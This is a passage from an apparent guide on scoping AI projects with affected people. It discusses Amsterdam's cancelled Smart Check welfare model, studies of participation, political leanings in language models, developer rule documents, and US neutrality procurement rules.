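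An early version required everyone to agree on the recommendation. Kawakami and colleagues dropped this requirement after participants said it was impractical because people in an agency have different values and goals. Some front-line workers wanted to meet among themselves first and bring their concerns to the main group in writing. One thought attendance should be compulsory, since only certain kinds of people would volunteer.

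The guidebook's main weakness is that it brings in the public last. The workshops are designed for agency staff, and sessions with community members would need further work, according to the guidebook. Residents therefore see the recommendation only after the agency has written it, although advocates helped write the questions and wanted to join the discussions. An agency can also be wrong about whom it has heard from. One leader said the agency used to claim that "the community" was informing its work, then realised that the people it had heard from were not necessarily those its decisions affected.

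The agencies planned pilots, but there appears to be no published trial of the guidebook. Nobody has yet shown that agencies using it reject more bad projects or choose better ones.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted affected people about a real welfare AI system and left an unusually full record. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes the project. Reporters for Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw based it on interviews, several versions of the model, and data the city disclosed.

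When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

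Amsterdam officials knew that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city therefore chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain, and left out nationality, gender and postal codes. It defined fairness to mean that applicants of different backgrounds should be equally likely to face a needless investigation. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all gave their approval.

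The Participation Council, a committee of 15 people including benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city on welfare. The Smart Check team first presented its plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, and the final model scored applicants on 15 facts, such as their assets and previous benefits. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It added that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate". Openresearch.amsterdam, which published the city's own account in 2024, lists a further objection, that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

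When the fraud rate is 3 per cent, even a useful model flags many honest people. In the earlier benefits office example, the rule that caught 18 errors also flagged 97 sound applications. The council's 3 per cent figure doesn't quite fit Smart Check, because it counts only fraud and the model looked for serious errors of any kind. But the objection to scoring every applicant to find a few doesn't depend on the exact rate.

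The city kept the changes to the variables and continued the project. In the terms used above, it had consulted the council without sharing the decision. The elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

### The tests, the pilot and the cancellation

In the first bias test, in May 2022, the model wrongly flagged non-Western nationals at almost twice the rate of Western ones, and men at a rate 14 per cent higher than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

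To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases of meaningful error by people with a non-Western nationality, and more weight to such cases by people with a Western nationality. The model then learned a weaker link between errors and the characteristics that non-Western applicants tended to share. In new tests, it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and it was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

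Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, was not persuaded. He pointed out that a model can treat migrants fairly as a group and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also thought it wrong in principle to use data about the past to judge how citizens will behave.

In the pilot, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications that staff also reviewed. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding those who needed checking. Its bias had also reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers were. One possible reason is that the model was trained on data about 3,400 people whom investigators had already looked into, whereas the pilot covered ordinary applicants.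 The journalists' own analysis found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children, a bias the city had not tested for.

In Openresearch.amsterdam's more favourable account, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on whether the model worked, but in both the city could not rule out discrimination. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project for that reason, and the city council later agreed. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

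Some staff thought this was a mistake. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. He also doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported it, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found biased. The city promised a report on their bias but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old system discriminated: "But we have always said that".

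The pilot's failure supports the council's fear that the model would discriminate, but does not prove the council was right to reject the whole idea. A better model might have passed, and stopping in March 2022 would have left the caseworkers in charge. The council's objections about rights and proportionality would have applied even to a model that passed every test. The city learned about its caseworkers' bias by continuing, though it could have tested them without building anything.

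The larger mistake was in the scoping. By the time the council saw the plan, the city had worked on it for about two years, and the question was whether to accept an algorithm for finding suspicious applications. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the real problems were the cost of living, the paperwork needed to keep benefits, and recipients' sense that officials distrusted them. De Zwart asked why the city didn't look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. These are different projects, and the city could have compared them in 2019 without much time or money.

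Amsterdam still did more than many governments. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and that France's social security agency had never audited its own for bias. But Amsterdam's public record does not yet reflect the result. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. Amsterdam also discontinued the Participation Council as of 2024.

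### How late and how weak most participation is

The Participation Council had more influence than most participants get. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface, but only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them comment on details such as the model's features or thresholds. None let them reject AI as a solution. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play to learn what people wanted, 57 involved them only once.

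The zero for rejecting AI is partly due to how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. They searched for papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would probably have missed a project that people stopped at the first meeting. The other figures are more informative, because the search did not exclude projects that consulted people twice or asked them about thresholds.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) found different timing in a collection of 131 projects from around the world. Participation was most common in problem formulation (85 projects), followed by governance (72) and evaluation (57). Sixteen projects included it in model training and nine in model development. Thirty-nine were community-led, but only three were examples of co-governance.

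The difference comes mostly from what each study counted. Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for affected people, their representatives or front-line staff to influence decisions, and excluded projects that had only tested a product on users. Projects chosen this way will show more early participation. This selection method also favours projects with good websites in English or German. Neither study can show how common early participation is among all AI projects, most of which never publish anything about it.

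The studies agree that affected people seldom take part in designing the model itself, though teams make many value-laden choices at that stage. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council had its clearest effect in the discussion of variables.

### The charge of participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn that AI developers might use the appearance of public involvement to justify what they wanted to do anyway, which they call "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who solve picture puzzles to get into a website are doing work, because they label images for AI training, but without pay or consent. Consultation brings people in for short projects, sometimes because a permit requires it. Justice requires long partnerships that benefit both sides, and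 Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can maintain these while selling the same product everywhere. They recommend that developers ask for consent, pay people for their work, fit each consultation to its setting, and use the language of justice only when they practise it.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that the problem persists even when officials mean well, because their records cannot hold some kinds of feedback. An agency can easily report six meetings and a list of concerns about data security, but it has nowhere to record "do not build this". Pandey and Saxena call this the *legibility trap* and examine 22 documents from three American cases to show how it works.

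Allegheny County's FAQ on its child-protection tool mentions six community meetings about the project. The county's records list staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as participants. None of the documents list any participants from the families whose data the tool would score.

The Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents testified against it for years. One of them, Tawana Petty, told the council in 2020 that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councillor who supported the contract replied that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council renewed it. A later ordinance requires a public hearing and a vote on new surveillance technology, but lets the police define the emergencies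 in which they can skip the vote.

Oakland comes closest to sharing the decision. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of failing to give the commission documents it had requested.

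Pandey and Saxena's claim that the demands that would most constrain an agency are missing from every official record is stronger than these cases support. Documents cannot show everything people said in a meeting. Amsterdam is also a counterexample, because the city published the Participation Council's demand to stop, along with its reasons. The record was complete, but the council could not enforce its advice. Oakland's law suggests that a partial remedy is to legally require consultation before a project goes ahead and to give the people consulted enough staff and information to use it.

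### Representation and cost

A council of fifteen people cannot speak for Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. Those who join may be angrier, better informed or less busy than the rest. Officials can use this to dismiss any criticism, and campaigners can cite the council to claim support they may not have.

How much this matters depends on what the team wants to learn. A group of 15 is too small to show how many recipients object to an algorithm, so the team needs a survey for that. But a single member can expose a false assumption, such as the belief that a delayed payment is a minor inconvenience. Drawing members at random from the list of recipients would reduce self-selection, and separate meetings can help people who would keep quiet in front of officials.

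Many teams consult stand-ins instead of the people a project will affect. In the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, teachers acted as children, actors played patients, and companies asked employees from similar backgrounds. Other teams trained a model on people's stated preferences and used its predictions as their votes. Stand-ins can be useful when a law or a safety concern prevents a team from involving the affected people, but the surveys on welfare show how wrong outsiders' guesses can be, even with money at stake. A stand-in also has less reason than an affected person to tell the team to stop.

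Teams usually limit participation because they lack time, money or support. Delgado and colleagues' interviewees described short deadlines, uncertain funding and managers with other priorities. One said that participation sometimes meant two hours, but that this was "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token session can take people's time, give them nothing in return and make it harder to ask for a proper session later.

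The fees need not be large. Paying 15 people €30 an hour for three meetings of three hours would cost 15 × 9 × €30 = €4,050, less than 1 per cent of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. Recruitment, childcare, travel and staff time would add to this, perhaps several times as much. The delay, or the loss of a project that managers want, may matter more than the money.

Scale is a harder problem, because a company may sell one system in hundreds of towns. Participation can sometimes grow with a project. Elmqvist and colleagues point to a translation effort for more than 30 African languages in which people without formal training helped create the data and made scientific contributions. But those contributors were helping to build something they wanted, and it would be harder to find volunteers in every town to debate a fraud detector.

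Participants also run out of time and patience. Petty said that after years of campaigning in Detroit she was "beyond exhausted". A team can spare people most of the work by testing its choices first. The hospital's panel should spend its meetings on the goal, the definition of decline and the threshold. It doesn't need to discuss whether to average vital signs over an hour or half an hour, because that choice changed the result for very few patients.

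## How to surface values in general-purpose models

The hospital's panel can discuss a threshold because the alert program does one job. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can summarise a patient's notes, draft a speech or explain a war. Their developers don't pick a target variable or threshold for each task, and they have no single group of affected people to consult.

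They still make value-laden choices, but at other points. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, describe a model's outlook as something that builds up in layers:

| Layer | Example of a choice | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | How much to include from each language | The model's developer |
| Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant | Which of two answers a hired rater should prefer | The developer and the raters |
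| System prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before any question | Whether to volunteer an opinion | The developer, then any company that builds on the model |
| Application | Which documents the model can consult | The company that builds on the model |
| Conversation | Which language to ask in | The user |

Bias is also harder to define when a system has no single use, because bias is a departure from some standard. A benefits office can compare a model's results with the law, but no law specifies the right tone for a paragraph about Edward Snowden. Murray-Rust and colleagues therefore prefer to ask what position a model's answers take. They do not claim that a model is a person or is responsible for what it writes. They distinguish the creators' own positions, the behaviour the creators intend, and the behaviour the model shows. Evidence about one can be weak evidence about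 the others, as the best-known study of political leanings in language models illustrates.

### What models write about political figures

Many earlier tests gave models political questionnaires, but the answers often changed with the wording of a question or the order of the options, and few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used more ordinary prompts, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people from recent history, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description as something "someone wrote" and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

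The researchers had also tagged each person with political positions, using 61 tags such as support for or opposition to the European Union. They could then average a model's ratings of everyone with a given tag.

Both the language of the prompt and the developer's region affected how models rated people. Models answering in English, French or Spanish were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. In Russian, they were more critical of the West. The gap was widest when language and region changed together. American models answering in English gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

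Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive positions, and xAI's Grok to people who supported national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's model favoured people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's favoured those associated with central planning.

Dolan (2026) reported on the study in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* when *npj Artificial Intelligence* published it. Both titles go further than the data, because Buyl and colleagues compared models by company and country and never measured the creators' views. Companies in one country tend to share laws, customers, raters and sources of text, and any of these could produce a regional pattern without anyone at the company wanting it. Buyl and colleagues suggest that the two Chinese models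 differ because Baidu serves the home market and Alibaba wants to compete abroad. They say they did not try to identify causes, since most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

The American results are also hard to explain by the creators' politics alone. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, which is probably not how someone would have grouped them based on the companies' public reputations.

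Comparing a model before and after post-training gives better evidence of where a leaning enters. In tests of models from seven developers, six models shifted during post-training in the direction associated with the developer's own country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before this stage and strongly favourable afterwards. The French company Mistral's model favoured France only when the prompt was in French. These results show that the change happens at a stage the developer controls, but they can't show whether anyone intended it. Raters could cause such a shift without being instructed to, by preferring the more familiar of two answers.

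There are further reasons for care in reading political scores:

- Each model judged its own text. Two models could write the same description, read its tone differently, and get different scores.
- A description that lists a politician's convictions will seem more negative than one that leaves them out, and both can be accurate.
- The scores are relative. They show which models are more favourable than others, but not which one is right or neutral.
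- Some regions had few models. The results for Arabic countries come from two, one from the United Arab Emirates and one from Saudi Arabia.
- Models often avoid political questions altogether, and a test can mistake a bland or evasive answer for a balanced one.

The models also date from 2024, so the rankings are not a guide to what a team would buy today. The method is more useful now than the rankings, because a team can still have a model do an ordinary task and then ask somebody else to judge the result.

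### The rules that developers publish

Two of the largest developers publish long documents on how their models should behave. These documents are the closest thing to an assumption register for a general-purpose model, and they are good evidence of what the developers intend.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model to be very helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. Anthropic says that commercial success allows it to do research on the most advanced models and to influence policy and industry norms. The whole enterprise depends on this assumption, and people outside the company can dispute it because Anthropic has written it down. The constitution also covers how Claude should weigh the wishes of Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users. Anthropic may add more specific guidelines, for example on medical advice, but these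 should never conflict with the constitution.

Changes between versions can be as informative as the text. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the 2023 constitution referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas the new one never uses the term "human rights". It does cover some of the same topics, such as privacy, equal treatment and political freedom. Only testing could show whether dropping the term changed Claude's answers. But a hospital that has promised to respect its patients' human rights can't assume that the model's developer has made the same promise in the same words. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* adds that Anthropic does not specify who has to approve changes.

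OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) connects the document to OpenAI's belief that wide access to AI is better than control by a few, which is a political position as well as a commercial one. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the business that builds on the model, then the user's. Lower-ranked instructions can change many defaults but not the firmest rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, so a user who wants a one-sided essay can ask for one.

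A team looking for hidden choices can start with the word "objective". Before a model can present both sides of a dispute, someone has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides and which have a correct answer. Much of this depends on raters and training examples, and the public sees little of either. Developers can also be vague about their data. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5's training data as "diverse datasets" from the internet, partners, users and trainers, which omits how much came from each source.

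Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. When OpenAI released an earlier version of its Model Spec, it reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models followed the rules much better than before but still had considerable room to improve.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Both companies have asked members of the public what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants in the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more stress on objectivity and making the model accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained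 one model on each version. The model trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In 2025 OpenAI surveyed just over 1,000 people from several countries for its collective alignment project. Participants ranked answers to value-laden requests, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec. It reported broad agreement, changed the spec in some places where participants disagreed with it, and declined to make other changes that the survey responses suggested.

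These projects show that public input can alter the rules. But each company consulted the public and then decided alone which results to adopt. A thousand people also cannot represent everyone who uses a model worldwide, and it is hard to foresee how a general rule will affect uses nobody has thought of yet. For example, a participant who votes for "be impartial" may never have pictured a patient asking whether to refuse an operation.

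### When a system prompt changes the answers

The clearest case of instructions shifting a chatbot's political answers involves Grok. In May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users on the social network X asked about unrelated things. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI reversed the change, the answers stopped, and the company began publishing its system prompts. The only account of what happened inside the company is its own, but the cause is still much easier to establish than in a comparison of different companies' models, because the answers started and stopped suddenly.

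To learn a model's values, a buyer has to test the model as well as read its system prompt, which shows only what somebody wanted it to do. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found contradictory evidence on how well they work. In some studies, stating values explicitly made unsafe answers rarer. In others, models stopped following instructions during long conversations, or followed a lower-ranked instruction more reliably than a higher-ranked one. Changing the order of the instructions could also change the answers.

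### The US rules on ideological neutrality

The United States government has tried to make political neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle forbids them to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

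The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must put the principles into new contracts, and into existing ones where practicable. They must ask every seller for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

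The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has since softened its own contract language. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the March 2026 draft required sellers to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, while the June draft dropped that qualifier and required them to ensure compliance. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the revised draft, including the principles, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Sellers must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model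 that prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and suspend its use at any time.

The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original order. Its memo of 20 October 2026 gives buyers template language that they can adapt to each purchase to enforce the principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

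### Whether anyone can specify neutrality

There is a reasonable case for a rule like this. A citizen who asks a government chatbot about a tax form should not get a political lecture, whichever party is in office. The order's exception for judgements that users can see is also sensible, because users who know about a slant can allow for it.

The first problem is deciding what counts as ideology. The order calls DEI a dogma, which takes one side in a dispute over whether such policies impose a political doctrine or give people equal treatment. OMB avoided taking a side by dropping the example, but then someone else has to decide what counts. Under the GSA clause, the government makes that decision when it writes the tests. Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is itself a cultural and political idea, which makes rules that enforce it easy to abuse. They would rather governments require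 openness about design choices and prevent a few models from dominating.

The two principles can also conflict. OMB suggests that agencies may ask for the results of bias tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for the best argument for raising a tax, then for the best argument for cutting it, and compare the quality of the answers. This works well when both requests are reasonable, but if one rests on a false claim, such as the wrong date for an election, the model would have to be less truthful to treat them equally. Whoever writes the pairs has to decide which positions deserve equal treatment, and people disagree about that for some questions.

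Intent is also hard to prove. The order forbids *intentional* encoding of ideological judgements, but testing a model's answers can show only that they lean one way. An agency would need internal documents, or a system prompt as explicit as Grok's, to prove that someone intended the lean.

Critics also question how the order is enforced. Hickok supports the aim of nonpartisan AI but objects that sellers evaluate their own models, that users' complaints go to the seller, and that most large developers already had contracts when OMB issued its memo. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined other groups in warning OMB that buying Grok violated the order, citing its answers about South Africa and the Holocaust. The government was still expanding its use of Grok when she wrote in March 2026.

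The philosophical objection is strong against a general promise of neutrality but much weaker against a narrow one. For example, a city can require a chatbot to describe every candidate in a local election at the same length and from the same kinds of source. People might still argue about the sources, but they could check whether the chatbot complied. OMB recognises that the use matters. Its example is a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truthfulness will probably matter more than ideological neutrality.

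### Scoping a project on a bought model

A team that builds on someone else's model knows what the system is for, which gives it one advantage over the model's developer. If the hospital wants to use a general-purpose model to answer patients' questions about their treatment, it can compare the answers with its own medical guidance, and it has a definite group of people to consult.

The team should first write down the behaviour it wants in cases where good answers conflict. If a patient wonders whether to refuse an operation, should the model set out the options, repeat the surgeon's recommendation or tell the patient to talk to a nurse? If the hospital doesn't choose, the model's developer in effect chooses for it. The patient panel is well placed to discuss this before anyone sees a demonstration.

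Next come questions for the seller. OMB's list for federal agencies is a useful starting point, even for a buyer with no interest in the order itself. For the hospital, the questions might be:

- What instructions does the model receive before ours, and did a reseller add any of them?
- Which medical topics does it refuse to discuss?
- What did you tell your raters about judging medical answers?
- What did your bias tests ask, in which languages, and can we see the prompts?
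- Did you change the model to satisfy another country's regulations?
- How much notice will we get before you change the model or its instructions?

A seller may not know or may decline to answer, especially if it is only a reseller. The team can then record its best guess in the assumption register, along with a test that could disprove it. A hospital has less bargaining power than the federal government, but it can compare sellers by how much they will disclose.

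The tests should use the hospital's own task, since a good score on a political questionnaire reveals little about how a model talks to a frightened patient. The team can adapt Buyl and colleagues' two-step method by collecting ordinary answers to realistic questions, then asking nurses and former patients, who don't know which model or prompt produced each answer, what the writer seems to want the patient to do. Some questions should come in pairs, such as one from a patient inclined to have the operation and one from a patient inclined to refuse it. The team should also vary the language, since Mistral's model showed its preference only in French, and place some questions late in a long conversation, when a model may no longer follow its instructions. Running every test with and without the hospital's system prompt shows whether the prompt has any effect.

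The number of questions matters. If a model pushes patients towards one choice in a share s of its answers, the chance of seeing this at least once in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If the problem appears in 5 per cent of answers (s = 5 per cent), the team has only a 40 per cent chance of seeing it in ten answers, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The team would need 59 answers for a 95 per cent chance. Answers to similar questions are not fully independent, so in practice it would need more, and it should spread them over many kinds of question.

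Some values become apparent only when people use a model. For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues asked 12 researchers who used language models in their work to keep a "misalignment diary" for two weeks before a workshop. Whenever an answer didn't fit the situation, the participants recorded what they had wanted, where the answer went wrong and what they did about it. In the workshops, which lasted about three hours, they worked out which values had been at risk, such as research integrity and sustainability. The participants came from the organisers' own academic networks, and the study didn't compare the diaries with a simpler method, such as a complaints form. But a diary needs few resources and could be used in other fields. A nurse, for example, might note that an accurate answer about side effects was too blunt for someone who had just received a diagnosis.

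The register needs a condition for reopening these entries, because a developer can change a model or its system prompt without any action by the hospital. The team should record the version it tested, keep its questions, and ask them again after every change it learns of, and at regular intervals in case it misses one.

Some participants in the diary study also considered not using the model a legitimate response to a clash of values. The hospital should estimate the cost of that option too. If most of the patients' questions are about ten common procedures, ten good leaflets and a nurse on the telephone may serve patients better than the model, and the hospital would know who chose the wording.

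## How to decide, record and check the result

The hospital that wants overnight alerts now has an assumption register, test results, experts' advice and the views of its patient panel. Someone has to use these to make a decision, and the team has to leave a record that shows an outsider how it reached that decision.

### Four possible decisions

The hospital can build the program, build it under conditions, choose an alternative without AI, or stop and leave the night shift as it is. To compare these fairly, it has to cost the alternative as carefully as the program. In an invented example, the program costs €120,000 a year and gets a nurse to 30 declining patients sooner, while an extra night nurse costs €70,000 a year and does the same for 24. The nurse costs less per patient, about €2,900 compared with €4,000, but the program reaches six more patients, at about €8,300 for each additional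 patient. Whether that is a good use of the hospital's money is a value judgement, and the register should name the person who made it.

People who disagree about a project may be tempted to approve it with conditions, because everyone gets something. Each condition needs a number, a date and a consequence, and "we will monitor alert fatigue" has none of these. The hospital could instead run the program on one ward until 30 June, then switch it off unless the director of nursing renews it. The director could renew it only if nurses had answered at least nine in ten alerts within 15 minutes. Ending the program by default matters because otherwise someone would have to argue for shutting down a system that colleagues had spent months building.

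### Who can stop a project

People who try to stop a launch may face personal consequences. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies and found that work on fairness often depended on individuals who cared about it. One practitioner felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the company had no set point for raising objections. Another wondered how to give everyone a "big red button" without making whoever pressed it "the stop-ship person".

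Some of these companies had already dealt with a similar problem in accessibility (making products usable for disabled people). One participant recalled that teams used to launch products despite accessibility faults, but "now they definitely block shipping". With a formal check in place, teams knew what had to happen, no matter who raised the fault.

Before work begins, the team should therefore name in the plan the post that has the power to stop the project. Whoever holds that post needs control over the budget or over permission to use the system, and their bonus or reputation should not depend on the launch. At the hospital, this could be the medical director, alongside the patient panel, which already has the power to stop the project. Any nurse or programmer should be able to pause the work by objecting, and the medical director should then have to answer in writing within a week.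 In Amsterdam, the Participation Council had no power to stop the welfare model Smart Check, but the alderman did and cancelled it.

### Unresolved disagreements and reasons to reopen

Some disagreements will outlast the scoping stage. Suppose a night nurse still thinks a threshold of 0.2 will produce too many alerts, and the medical director keeps it anyway. If the team writes only "discussed alert fatigue" in the minutes, nobody can later tell there was a dispute. A better entry contains the nurse's objection in the nurse's own words, the director's reason for overruling it, the date, and a result that would show the nurse was right. The nurse should approve the wording before the team closes the entry. If alerts do go unanswered, the nurse can point to the entry instead of starting the argument again.

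Each entry in the register has its own condition for reopening it. Some events should also send the team back to the whole register:

- *New users or patients.* The hospital extends the program to the maternity ward.
- *New data.* It buys monitors that take readings every minute instead of every four hours.
- *A changed proxy.* Intensive care gets ten more beds, so doctors transfer patients who would previously have stayed on the ward.
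- *A supplier's update.* The company behind a bought model changes the model or its instructions.
- *A departure.* An entry's owner leaves, and nobody is watching its condition any more.

A changed proxy is the easiest of these to miss, because the software keeps working. The records still list transfers, but a transfer no longer indicates the same degree of illness. The team should also review the register at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, in case nobody notices a change.

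### A test for assessors

An assessor who took no part in the project can look for four things: entries from before development began, alternatives that the team rejected, written replies to objections, and at least one design change that came out of the process. Here are two imaginary records for the hospital's program:

| Evidence | Good record | Hollow record |
|---|---|---|
| Early entries | The file history shows 14 entries on 3 February. The team first trained a model on 20 April. | All 30 entries date from 9 November, a week before the approval meeting. |
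| Rejected alternatives | An extra night nurse at €70,000 a year, with the director of nursing's reasons for trying the program first. | "We compared several algorithms." |
| Replies to objections | A doctor objected that transfers depend on free beds. The team agreed in writing on 2 March. | "Clinicians gave positive feedback." |
| A traceable change | On 9 March the team replaced transfers with doctors' judgements of who had declined, citing the doctor's objection. | The team renamed the "risk score" a "care alert". |

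The hollow record has twice as many entries and may look more thorough in a meeting. The assessor should check dates in the file history, since anyone can type an earlier date into a document. The assessor should then trace one change back to the person who prompted it and ask them whether the account is right. If the doctor doesn't remember objecting, the team may have invented the story afterwards.

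A team may occasionally get its first plan right and have no change to show, but it should still be able to point to a test that could have changed the plan. For example, the doctors' review of patients who stayed on the ward might have found too few declines to reopen the definition. The assessor should be much more suspicious of a register with 30 entries, none of which could have changed the design.

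Real records are often mixed. Amsterdam could show a traceable change, the removal of age from Smart Check, but would do badly on timing because it consulted the Participation Council late. Passing the test also doesn't make a decision right, since a hospital could carefully document its reasons for ignoring its nurses and still be wrong to ignore them.

### How checklists become box-ticking

Even well-meaning people can produce hollow records. Madaio and colleagues held 14 interviews to design a fairness checklist, then 27 workshops in which participants criticised a draft. Many participants wanted a checklist because it would make fairness an official part of the job. One product manager said that when a team is short of time, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes".

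Participants also predicted that if a checklist item set a number to reach, teams would find a way to reach it without making the product fairer. Managers might also earn rewards for appearing to have done the right thing. One participant remembered people ticking off security checklists and then assuming they were safe, when "they were not good."

Airlines had similar trouble with checklists decades earlier. As Madaio and colleagues recount, pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks, or ran several together, and so missed critical actions. Misused checklists contributed to a series of crashes in the 1980s. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures.

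The researchers therefore avoided fixed thresholds and yes-or-no questions, and told teams to "scrutinize" things such as the system's purpose. They also tied the checklist items to points where teams already pause, because an extra meeting is easy to cancel. This is sensible, but the study records only what practitioners expected from a checklist. The researchers had not yet tried theirs on live projects, so they could not show that it made any product fairer.

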